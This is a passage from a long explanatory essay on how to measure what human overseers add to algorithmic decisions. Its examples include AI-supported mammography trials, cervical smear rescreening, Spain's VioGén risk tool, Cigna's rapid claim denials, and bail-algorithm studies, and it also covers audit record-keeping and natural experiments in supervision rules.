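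The fall in false recalls is partly due to the arbitrators, who examined the disagreements between readers. They may also have dismissed some cancers. The 627 excludes any cancer that the first reader flagged and the arbitrators dismissed, because nobody tested those women at the time. An older Dutch study of film mammograms found one such case, compared with 37 extra cancers detected by double reading with consensus (Duijm and colleagues, 2009, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*).

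The second reader found an additional 83 cancers per 100,000 women in the Dutch study and 78 in the English one. The European Commission's review of earlier research gives a lower figure of 37. It also reports 48 fewer cancers between screening rounds and 443 more false alarms, though the increase in false alarms could plausibly be zero. Most of the studies it reviewed used film, which programmes have since replaced with digital images.

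The comparison with "the first reader alone" assumes that the first reader would read the same way without a second, but Coolen and colleagues warn that this may be wrong. If radiologists took more care knowing that no one else would check, the 82 cancers would overstate how much the second reader adds. They might also recall more women as a precaution, which would add to the false alarms.

The benefit of a second reading also depends on who does it. In the older Dutch study, two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. In England, the second readers did better than the first readers whether or not they could see the first decision, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that senior staff may read second more often. Some of the apparent benefit of a second opinion may therefore come from using a better reader,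 which a programme could get by having that person read first.

### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

Cancers that both readers miss appear in neither reader's records. Programmes learn about many of them by matching their records against later diagnoses. This identifies interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, usually because the woman has noticed a symptom. The programme then estimates its sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total number of screening-detected and interval cancers.

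The tumour in an interval cancer may have been invisible in the image or started growing after the scan, so the reader didn't necessarily make an error. To tell these cases from reader errors, experts have to reread the old scan, preferably mixed in with scans from healthy women so that they don't know which women later developed cancer. Counting interval cancers also leaves out some errors. If one reader misses a slow-growing tumour and another finds it at the next round, it counts as a success for the later round.

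The length of the screening interval also affects the figures. England screens women every three years and the Netherlands every two, so missed and new tumours have an extra year to come to light in England. Within a randomised trial, both groups have the same interval and should have about the same number of new tumours and of tumours that scans can't show, so a difference in interval cancers is much easier to attribute to how people read the scans.

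### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, compared standard double reading with a system in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The AI software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

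Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection and workload figures come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
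| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

The workload fell by about as much as the design would lead us to expect. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that roughly 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer.

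MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out a much worse result. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could exclude a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading passed, but the fall could be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

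An 18% rise in interval cancers would still matter, because single readers without AI had about 28% more of them than pairs did in the European Commission's review. If that difference applies to modern Swedish screening, the MASAI results make it unlikely that the AI group lost the whole benefit of a second reader, but it could have lost half of it.

The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because any cancer found at screening counts as a success. Based on the published rates, the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The other extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening round, or might never have caused symptoms. But the AI group's interval cancers included fewer large tumours (38 against 48), which would be a real benefit if the difference isn't due to chance.

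The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a programme like Sweden's can have one radiologist read most scans with AI support, without a large rise in interval cancers or more false alarms. It doesn't measure what the second radiologist contributed to those scans, because the AI group lost that reader and gained AI advice at the same time. Lund University, where the trial was based, confirms that the AI both sorted the scans and marked suspicious findings.

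The trial found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but it cannot separate the effect of removing the second reader from the effect of the AI's marks. Removing the reader might have lowered detection by 0.5 per 1,000 while the marks raised it by 1.9, or removing the reader might have had no effect while the marks raised detection by 1.4. Separating these effects would require two more groups, one in which two radiologists both see the marks and one in which a single radiologist reads the low-risk scans without them.

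In the Korean screening programme, one radiologist normally reads each scan. In a study there called AI-STREAM, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without. This suggests that AI advice helps a single reader, although the study was not randomised.

The second reader seems to add most on scans with high AI scores, which are the ones that two people still read in MASAI. Of the 949 cancers found at screening in the Norwegian study, only 69 had an AI score below the maximum, and in 21 of those just one of the two radiologists had flagged the scan. If only one of the two readers, chosen at random, had read each lower-scoring scan, the programme would have missed about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of the cancers it found. Across all scans, the second reader's share of the cancers found was 9% in England and 12% in the Dutch study. The Norwegian study was a test on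 old scans, and a programme using different software might miss more.

MASAI was also too short to show whether radiologists who read with AI for many years get worse at finding cancers the AI misses, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests they might.

### Trials that replace a reader

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, comes closer to isolating what the human reader adds. Two radiologists and an AI system judged the same scans, and the radiologists didn't see the AI's results. If any of them flagged a scan, it went to a consensus meeting, so the researchers could work out which cancers each combination would have found. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more), and AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more).

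In this design the AI didn't change how the radiologists read the scans, so its contribution is easier to separate from theirs than in MASAI. Radiologists at the consensus meeting still decided whom to recall, even when only the AI had flagged a scan, so "AI alone" still involved human judgment. The comparison also covers only cancers found at screening, so the percentages leave out any cancer that the AI and both radiologists missed.

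Guideline writers have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. The European Commission's guidelines, as they stood in July 2026, suggest keeping two readers and adding AI support, and not replacing double reading with a single reader and AI. They rate the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low. New non-binding Italian guidelines suggest using AI to select which scans need two readers, but not as the second reader, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. The Italian position follows MASAI's design quite closely.

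A much larger trial, EDITH, began in England on 23 November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every scan (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, 2026). EDITH may therefore show whether the second reader is necessary, but it won't show what the remaining radiologist adds.

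### Rescreening cervical smears

In the US, a cytotechnologist examines cervical smears under a microscope and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist, but reports most negative smears without anyone else seeing them. US rules require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of these negatives. *Informatics applied to cytology* describes this as a standard quality-control practice, along with rescreening smears from high-risk patients.

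A random 10% sample of negative smears contains about a tenth of the missed abnormalities, and the rescreener still has to notice them. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which rescreeners caught 30% of missed smears when even slightly atypical cells counted, and none when only more serious changes did. The figure of zero may be based on very few cases. At a 30% catch rate, rescreening the 10% sample would find about 3% of the missed abnormalities.

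When rescreeners catch few of the missed smears, laboratories also overestimate their own sensitivity. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 smears, 300 of them abnormal, and its screeners find 240. Of the 60 they miss, about six end up in the 10% sample, and the rescreener finds about two. The manager multiplies by ten, concludes that the screeners missed about 20, and reports a sensitivity of 92%, when the true figure is 80%. Renshaw and colleagues say that most laboratories using this method report well above 95%, while large blinded studies put the sensitivity of routine screening at around 80%.

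One recommended method is to have someone look quickly at every smear before the full screening. At a laboratory in Montreal, staff spent 45 to 90 seconds on each slide and recorded whether it looked abnormal. A different person then screened it fully without knowing the result. Because full screening finds most abnormal smears, the laboratory can check what share of those the quick look also caught, and use that share to estimate how many the full screening missed. For example, if the quick look caught 60% of the abnormal smears found by full screening, plus 12 that full screening missed, the estimated total missed by full screening is 12/0.6 = 20.

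With this method, the Montreal laboratory estimated its sensitivity at 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next, from a total of 51,792 smears. Individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. These figures are probably still too high, because the correction assumes that the quick look is equally good at finding the smears that full screening catches and the ones it misses. If both miss the same difficult smears, the correction underestimates the number of misses.

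The 10% rule may also deter careless screening and help laboratories to identify weak screeners.

Following patients uncovers far more of the most serious errors than rescreening a sample of smears. An audit of Poland's screening programme, *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports preceding the diagnoses of invasive cervical cancer*, identified 613 potentially false-negative smears among about three million taken between 2010 and 2013, or 2.1 per 10,000 negative results. A random 10% sample would have included about 61 of them, and rescreeners who caught 30% of those would have found about 18.

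The auditors then checked whether the abnormal cells had been on the slides at all. They asked three expert pathologists to re-examine the slides, mixed with others so that the experts would not know which patients had developed cancer. Laboratories refused or were unable to hand over some slides, so the auditors received 431 of the 613. The slides left out of the analysis resembled the others in almost every recorded respect, but the auditors could not tell whether the errors made on the missing slides were easier to see without examining those slides.

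## Whether human overrides of algorithms improve decisions

The Polish auditors needed years of follow-up and three expert pathologists to find out which smears the laboratories had misread. An override rate is far easier to obtain, because software can record every case where a person departs from its recommendation. But the rate only measures how often people disagree with the software, not whether they are right.

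Suppose that three police stations use software to estimate the risk that a violent man will attack his partner again. Each station assesses 10,000 women, and its officers raise the risk level in 500 cases:

| | Levels that were too low | Too-low levels that officers raised | Correct levels that officers raised | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station A | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| Station B | 2,000 | 400 | 100 | 20% |
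| Station C | 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |

Every station has an override rate of 5%. The officers at station A find every error and add none. At station B, the software makes four times as many errors and the officers miss most of them. The officers at station C do no better than picking 500 names at random.

### The 95% figure from Spain

Most police forces in Spain use software of this kind, called VioGén, which the government introduced in 2007. An officer interviews the woman, gathers other evidence and fills in a form. The software then calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets.

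Officers keep the level VioGén calculates in 95% of cases, according to an often-cited but old figure. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, traces the figure to a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times in 2024, but the article, which The Star republished, doesn't give the period it covers. The officials may have counted again or repeated the old number.

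The 2014 figure is weak evidence about what officers do now because the software has changed. A version introduced in March 2019 almost doubled the number of high-risk cases, according to AlgorithmWatch, and a new system, VioGén-2, followed in 2025. Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers did not change the score, which is a different claim. For example, if 95% of officers never changed a level and the other 5% changed a fifth of theirs, the override rate would be about 1%.

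Officers can correct the software's errors only when the calculated level is too low. The current rules, in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. They give the officer the final decision, but the officer can only raise the level, based on signs that the form doesn't capture. Raising a level from low to medium means that police must reassess the woman within 30 days instead of 60 or 90. If she was never in danger, the false intervention mostly harms other women, who get less police time.

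The override rate may also understate how much officers influence the result. They can redo the initial form as often as they need to for up to 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the police report. An officer who thinks the level is too low might therefore change a doubtful answer and get a higher level from the software. An override log would show that the officer accepted the final level, even though the officer's new answer had raised it.

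Killings seem to offer more direct evidence of missed errors, but they have to be compared with how common low ratings are. The New York Times examined judicial reports from 2010 to 2022 on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. About 83% of active cases in 2024 had one of those ratings, so if the ratings were worthless, we would expect about 81 of the 98 women to have had one. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but the ratings do appear to carry some information. The Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, has asked for a review of VioGén-2 because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating, but four cases are too few to show whether the tool is useful.

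We also don't know how many of the 55 an attentive officer would have moved to a higher level. In January 2022, police near Madrid accepted a low rating for Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours, and staff at her children's school who had seen signs of trouble, told the New York Times that police had not interviewed them. An officer who had spoken to them might have raised her level. Other women's cases may have looked no different from those of the thousands with low ratings who came to no further harm.

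### What 1.2 seconds can establish

Time records are another easily collected source of evidence. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, a large US health insurer. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

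Cigna's software, PxDx, checks whether the treatment on a claim matches a diagnosis on a list. A ProPublica reporter told OPB that it approves some of the matching claims automatically. A doctor signs denials for a batch of the others and can do so without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

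At that speed, each claim takes 0.2 seconds, so the 1.2-second average combines very fast decisions with slower ones. For example, doctors would average 1.2 seconds if they spent 0.2 seconds on each of 299,000 claims and five minutes on each of the other 1,000. An auditor would need the time spent on every claim, or at least the distribution of times, to know whether anyone's claim received a real review.

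Review time is most useful as an upper limit on what the reviewer could have done. Nobody can read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor who spends that long will catch almost none of the errors that only the records would reveal, even with the authority and training to find them. A long review is much weaker evidence of a high catch rate than a short review is of a low one, since the doctor may have left the file open without reading it.

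Time records also don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Perfect reviewers would have found about 3,000 errors if PxDx decided 99% of the 300,000 claims correctly, and 60,000 if it decided 80% correctly. According to OPB's interviewer, Cigna said in its defence that the system pays providers quickly and leaves doctors more time for complex cases, and that a denial should not cost patients more if they use in-network providers. Those points concern the time review takes and who pays for mistakes, but don't establish the error rate.

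Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in the federal court for California's Eastern District. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna breaks state insurance rules by failing to give claims a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. The complaint uses the 1.2-second figure but doesn't independently measure it. As with the Dutch fine against Uber, a court could find that no proper review took place and still not establish how many decisions one would have changed.

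Successful appeals would reveal some wrong denials, but only among patients who appealed. Courts have a similar problem when they try to check whether judges were right to override an algorithm.

### Why half the overrides in a bail court are hard to grade

In a made-up example, a judge decides bail for 1,000 defendants, and anyone who has to post bail stays in jail until trial. An algorithm recommends release for 700 and bail for 300. The judge overrides 200 of these recommendations, releasing 100 people recommended for bail and requiring bail from 100 recommended for release.

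Of the 100 people the judge released against the algorithm's advice, 25 committed a crime before trial. If we count a release as correct when no crime follows, the judge was right about the other 75. The 100 people the judge kept in jail against the algorithm's advice had no chance to offend, so anywhere from none to all of them might have done so if released. The judge was therefore right in 75 to 175 of the 200 overrides, or 38% to 88%.

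This is the selective labels problem, and more cases won't solve it. With 100,000 defendants in the same proportions, the range would still be 38% to 88%. If researchers assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones of the same age and criminal record, they could mistake a good override for a bad one. The judge may have jailed a defendant for threatening a witness in the courtroom, which isn't in the data.

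VioGén has a related problem, although police can record later attacks in all its cases. If a woman is not attacked after an officer raises her risk level and police protect her, the protection may have worked or she may never have been in danger. Either way, the records show a high-risk case with no attack. An auditor who counted every such case as a false alarm would penalise officers whose protection had worked.

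### Hiding the recommendation from the judge at random

The Dane County trial avoids part of this problem by randomising whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. Some defendants pay cash bail and go free, so the trial measures errors in the bail decision, not in who stays in jail.

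Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision by how the defendant would behave on a signature bond. The judge makes an error by giving a signature bond to somebody who then offends, or by requiring cash bail from somebody who would not have offended. The trial records the number of people who offend on signature bonds. For the other kind of error, this identity helps:

Needless cash bail = people who would not offend on a signature bond − people who got a signature bond and did not offend

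The first number on the right is unknown but, as explained earlier, it cancels when researchers subtract one randomly assigned group from the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 hearings:

| | Judge does not see the recommendation | Judge sees the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, defendant offends | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, defendant does not offend | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

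Suppose that, over 1,000 hearings, showing the judge the recommendation leads to ten fewer people offending on signature bonds. Ten more people get a signature bond and don't offend, so ten fewer people must have faced cash bail needlessly. The recommendation has therefore prevented 20 errors. In the real trial, seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate.

The trial also separates deference from independent agreement, which the Spanish figure can't do. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. If Spanish officers decided on a risk level before seeing the calculated one, and the two matched 93% of the time, an acceptance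 rate of 95% would not be a sign of automation bias.

The disagreements give the range for the judge's marginal contribution over the algorithm alone. The hearings where the two agreed don't matter here, because both were right or both were wrong. They disagreed in 232 of the 948 hearings where the judge saw the recommendation:

- In 162, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond. The defendant's behaviour shows who was right.
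- In 70, the algorithm recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail. How the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown.

Let k be the number of the 162 who offended. The judge was wrong about those k people, and the algorithm was wrong about the other 162 − k. The result most favourable to the algorithm is that none of the 70 would have offended, which gives the judge 70 more errors. The result least favourable to it is that all of them would have, which gives the algorithm 70 more. So:

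Extra errors by the algorithm alone = between 92 − 2k and 232 − 2k

If k were 30, the algorithm alone would make between 32 and 172 more errors than the judge. Whenever k is below 46, the lower limit is above zero, so the judge made fewer errors whatever the 70 hidden outcomes would have been. This simple version ignores chance and the other half of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the narrowest range that the trial can support without further assumptions.

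The algorithm made statistically significantly more errors than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime, whether or not the judge had seen its recommendation. In this court, then, the judge prevented more errors than they created. The algorithm's main fault was recommending cash bail for people who would not have offended. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

That conclusion treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If one offence is as bad as w cases of needless cash bail, the lower limit becomes 92 − (1 + w)k. With w = 10, the judge is certain to have done better only if eight or fewer of the 162 offended. Someone who cares mainly about preventing crime could therefore reasonably be less sure that the judge helped. The results come from interim data in one county and describe the judge's average performance.

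### Comparing judges who handle similar cases

Courts that won't run a randomized experiment may still assign cases to judges almost at random. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this near-random assignment to study bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. The paper tests whether the defendants each judge releases behave better or worse than those the algorithm would have released.

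Judges differ in how many people they want to release, so simply comparing their decisions with an algorithm's would not separate leniency from skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore adjust the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the adjusted algorithm releases the 75% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides only to release more people will do exactly as well as this algorithm, but one who disagrees with it about which defendants are dangerous will do better or worse, depending on whose assessments are more accurate.

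The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers have to estimate how those people would have behaved. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low risk scores, and 10% of those released miss court or commit a crime. Another judge releases 90% of a similar group, and 11% of those released do. If the pattern continues, the rate would be 12% for a judge who released everyone in the group. The algorithm would release everyone in the group, so 12% is the estimated rate under the algorithm.

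By this method, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges could have reduced misconduct by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The estimates depend on extrapolating beyond the observed cases. If misconduct rises faster among the defendants whom even lenient judges detain, the algorithm could look better than it is. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several other methods, including one that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and puts limits on the rest. The results were also similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction.

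The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so an auditor could not have used an override log to tell them apart. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and worse judges seem to differ in how they use information the algorithm doesn't have. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they were considering must have helped. The worse judges underperformed theirs and would have done better by applying their own usual rules consistently.

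When the researchers surveyed the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put far more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This strictness did not detectably reduce misconduct.

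Extra information probably also explains why the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did better than the professionals advised by a discriminatory model. But having extra information isn't enough, since the better and worse judges in the bail study sat in the same court.

Angelova and colleagues cite mixed results from other jobs. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. When doctors departed from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, most of the departures had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

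### How both bail studies can be right

The judge outperformed the algorithm in Dane County, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. The studies used different algorithms on different defendants, and one court's judges may be better than the other's. The studies also set the algorithm's cutoff differently, which alone could reverse the result.

In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of hearings and the judge required it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the formula as it stood. Angelova and colleagues would have first adjusted the cutoff until the algorithm required bail from 25% too. Here are 1,000 made-up defendants, 200 of whom would offend if released:

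| | Released | Released and offend | Detained needlessly | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 750 | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| Algorithm at its own cutoff | 640 | 85 | 245 | 330 |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 750 | 110 | 160 | 270 |

The judge makes 40 fewer errors than the algorithm does at its own cutoff, but 20 more than the algorithm would make if its cutoff were set to match the judge's release rate. The algorithm ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does, but its cutoff detains too many of them. The judge's overrides correct for the cutoff and make the ranking slightly worse. We don't know whether this happened in Dane County, but the formula's tendency to recommend needless cash bail is consistent with it.

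The right comparison depends on what would replace the judge. If the county would use the formula unchanged, the judge gets credit for being more lenient than the formula. If the county would first adjust the formula to release as many people as judges do, the judge can contribute only by choosing better whom to release. A county could also make that adjustment and keep the judge.

The algorithms leave plenty of room for good overrides. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools whose area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who offends than to a random person who doesn't, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. A judge with useful extra information could therefore improve on such a tool quite often, although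 a judge who also worries about blame or the next election may not be trying only to predict offending.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often. They find little evidence on when those overrides help. The two bail studies are the most informative on this question because both deal directly with the missing outcomes. Together they suggest that the value of an override depends heavily on the judge and on the algorithm's cutoff, but provide no general figure that a lawmaker could apply to another court.

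### What the 106 experiments compare

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covers 106 experiments and is easy to misread as a verdict on human oversight. Its benchmark is different from those in the bail studies:

| Evidence | People and machine together compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | The algorithm alone, at its own cutoff | The algorithm alone made more errors |
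| Angelova and colleagues | The algorithm alone, at each judge's release rate | About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Whichever was better, people alone or the machine alone | The combination did worse on average |

Suppose people alone are right 80% of the time, a machine alone 70%, and the two together 78%. The combination falls two points short of the meta-analysis's benchmark, which is the better of the two alone, but the overseer still adds eight points to the machine's accuracy. If the machine is right 80% of the time and people 70%, the same 78% means the overseer lowers the machine's accuracy by two points. The average across all 106 experiments mixes both situations, so it doesn't measure how much an overseer adds to a machine working alone.

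The results are more useful when split by whether people or the AI system performed better alone. The mid-Atlantic bail study resembles the experiments where the AI system was better, in which adding a human overseer tended to make decisions worse than the system's own. In the experiments where people were better, the combination tended to outperform both people and the AI system alone. Dane County only partly resembles these, because the judge's decisions did not improve after seeing the algorithm's recommendations.

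These are also averages over the experiments that researchers chose to run. The comparison includes only experiments that scored people alone, the machine alone and the two together, which is easiest when researchers already know the right answers. Laws tend to require overseers where the right answer is disputed, slow to appear or, as with bail, partly hidden. An organisation can't tell from the meta-analysis how its own overseer affects decisions, so it has to collect the data itself.

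### What an audit has to record

Most of the difficulties in this section come from something that nobody wrote down at the time. An audit that could measure an overseer's contribution would need these records:

| Record | Details that matter |
|---|---|
| The recommendation | The software version, the information it used, and any earlier results that the overseer replaced by changing an answer |
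| The human's decision | Who made it, how the case came to them, how long they took, and what they thought before seeing the recommendation |
| The reason | What the overseer knew that the software didn't, written down before the outcome |
| The outcome | The same measure for every case over a fixed period, plus any action that might have changed it |
| A sample of unreviewed cases | A random selection, including cases that the overseer approved without a proper check |

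Recording who handled each case and how it was assigned takes little effort. If a manager assigns cases at random, researchers can compare overseers the way Angelova and colleagues compared judges. But if the manager gives the hardest cases to the best overseer, that overseer may have the worst results.

Asking overseers to decide before they see the algorithm's recommendation takes more effort, but it helps distinguish agreement from deference. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences people's decisions, recommended this order in comments to the New York Times. An organisation could limit the extra work by doing this for a random tenth of cases.

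In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas recommends that officers add a written justification to the score. An officer can write a convincing justification for a bad decision, so justifications are more useful when there are enough outcomes to check them against. For example, a court could compare the outcomes of overrides that cite a defendant's mental health with those that cite an out-of-state address, and tell judges which kind tends to be right.

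Checking individual overseers takes many more cases than checking reasons across a whole organisation. As calculated earlier, it takes roughly 185 changed decisions to distinguish an overseer who is right in 60% of them from one who is guessing. At an override rate of 5%, that means about 3,700 cases. A judge might handle that many in a few years, but an officer responsible for 100 women at a time probably would not.

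The outcome has to include what happened after the decision as well as the final harm. For a woman in VioGén, that means recording the patrols and court orders she received. Even then, researchers would need to compare similar women who received different levels of protection to work out what it prevented.

An organisation can't detect the errors its overseer misses without a sample of unreviewed cases, even if all its other records are complete. In low-stakes work, it can let a random share of the software's recommendations take effect without human review and compare the results with those of reviewed cases. It can't reasonably do this in decisions about bail or women in danger. It can still have a second reviewer examine a random sample of cases where the overseer accepted the software's recommendation, without showing that reviewer the recommendation or the overseer's decision.

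A sample of about 384 of Cigna's denials would be enough to estimate the error rate to within three percentage points, if the true rate were around 10%. Independent doctors would open each patient's file and decide whether the insurer should have paid. If they found that 10% of the sampled denials were wrong, between 21,000 and 39,000 of the 300,000 denials were probably wrong. At ten minutes a file, the review would take 64 hours, compared with the 100 hours Cigna's doctors spent denying all 300,000 claims.

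## What happened when supervision rules changed

An audit usually covers an organisation that already has an overseer, so the auditors must estimate what would have happened without one. When lawmakers drop or introduce a requirement, some places may go without an overseer while others keep theirs, and researchers can compare the two. This is a useful natural experiment if lawmakers changed the rule for reasons unrelated to safety trends in each place.

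Comparing death rates before and after a supervision rule changes measures the effect of the legal requirement, which can differ from the effect of supervision itself. If a state stops requiring doctors to supervise a certain kind of nurse but every hospital keeps its supervisors, the rule change won't affect the death rate, even if those supervisors save many lives.

### How to compare two changes

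Death rates also change for reasons unrelated to supervision, such as better drugs, so a before-and-after comparison in one state isn't enough. A method called difference-in-differences takes the change in a place that dropped the rule and subtracts the change in a place that kept it. Here are two made-up states:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications per 1,000 patients, state A (drops the rule) | 30 | 28 | −2 |
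| Complications per 1,000 patients, state B (keeps the rule) | 28 | 23 | −5 |
| Patients with a supervising doctor, state A | 90% | 50% | −40 points |
| Patients with a supervising doctor, state B | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Complications fell in state A after it dropped the rule, so its own figures make the change look harmless. But they fell further in state B:

Effect of dropping the rule = (−2) − (−5) = 3 more complications per 1,000 patients

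That is an average over all patients in state A, most of whom had the same supervision as before. If the rule affected patients only through supervision, all three extra complications occurred among the 40% who lost their supervisor, and the supervisors had been preventing 3/0.40 = 7.5 complications per 1,000 of those patients.

The calculation works only if the rule substantially changes what people do. If the supervised share in state A had fallen by only 0.1 percentage points, researchers would have to divide the difference in complications by 0.001, so a chance difference of 0.1 per 1,000 would look like an effect of 100 per 1,000.

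The comparison also assumes parallel trends, meaning that state A would have seen the same fall of five as state B if it had kept the rule. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more believable if the two states' figures moved together in the years before the change.

Finally, the mix of cases has to stay stable. If small hospitals in state A respond to the new rule by taking on operations they used to send to the city, the state's patients before and after the change are no longer comparable.

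### Nurse anaesthetists in the United States

Anaesthesiologists, who are doctors, and nurse anaesthetists give most anaesthetics in American hospitals. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, used to pay for a nurse's anaesthetic only if a doctor supervised, though that doctor could be the surgeon. Since November 2001, state governors have been able to opt out of this requirement by writing to the agency that runs Medicare, and 14 states had done so by 2005.

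In *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) analysed 481,440 hospitalisations of Medicare patients between 1999 and 2005. They found no evidence that opting out of the supervision requirement led to more deaths or complications, and recommended that Medicare drop the requirement in every state.

They also set out two conditions for the opt-outs to have had any effect on patients. Hospitals had to change who gave the anaesthetics, and the change had to make a difference to the patient. Their own figures show that the first condition barely held. These are the shares of cases with a nurse anaesthetist and no anaesthesiologist:

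| | 1999 | 2001 | 2005 | Change, 1999–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that opted out | 17.6% | 20.2% | 22.5% | +4.9 points |
| Other states | 7.0% | 9.2% | 12.0% | +5.0 points |
| Difference in changes | | | | −0.1 points |

The nurse-only share of cases rose by similar amounts in states that opted out and states that didn't. Iowa was the first to opt out, in December 2001, so 2001 is a better starting point than 1999. From 2001, the share rose by 2.3 percentage points in the opt-out states and 2.8 points elsewhere. If the opt-outs affected staffing, the effect was too small to distinguish from the national trend.

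If going without an anaesthesiologist doubled a patient's risk of dying from 2% to 4%, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the share of cases handled by nurses alone would change the statewide death rate by two deaths per 100,000 patients. No study of this size could detect that change, so it would have found "no harm" even if anaesthesiologists were saving many lives.

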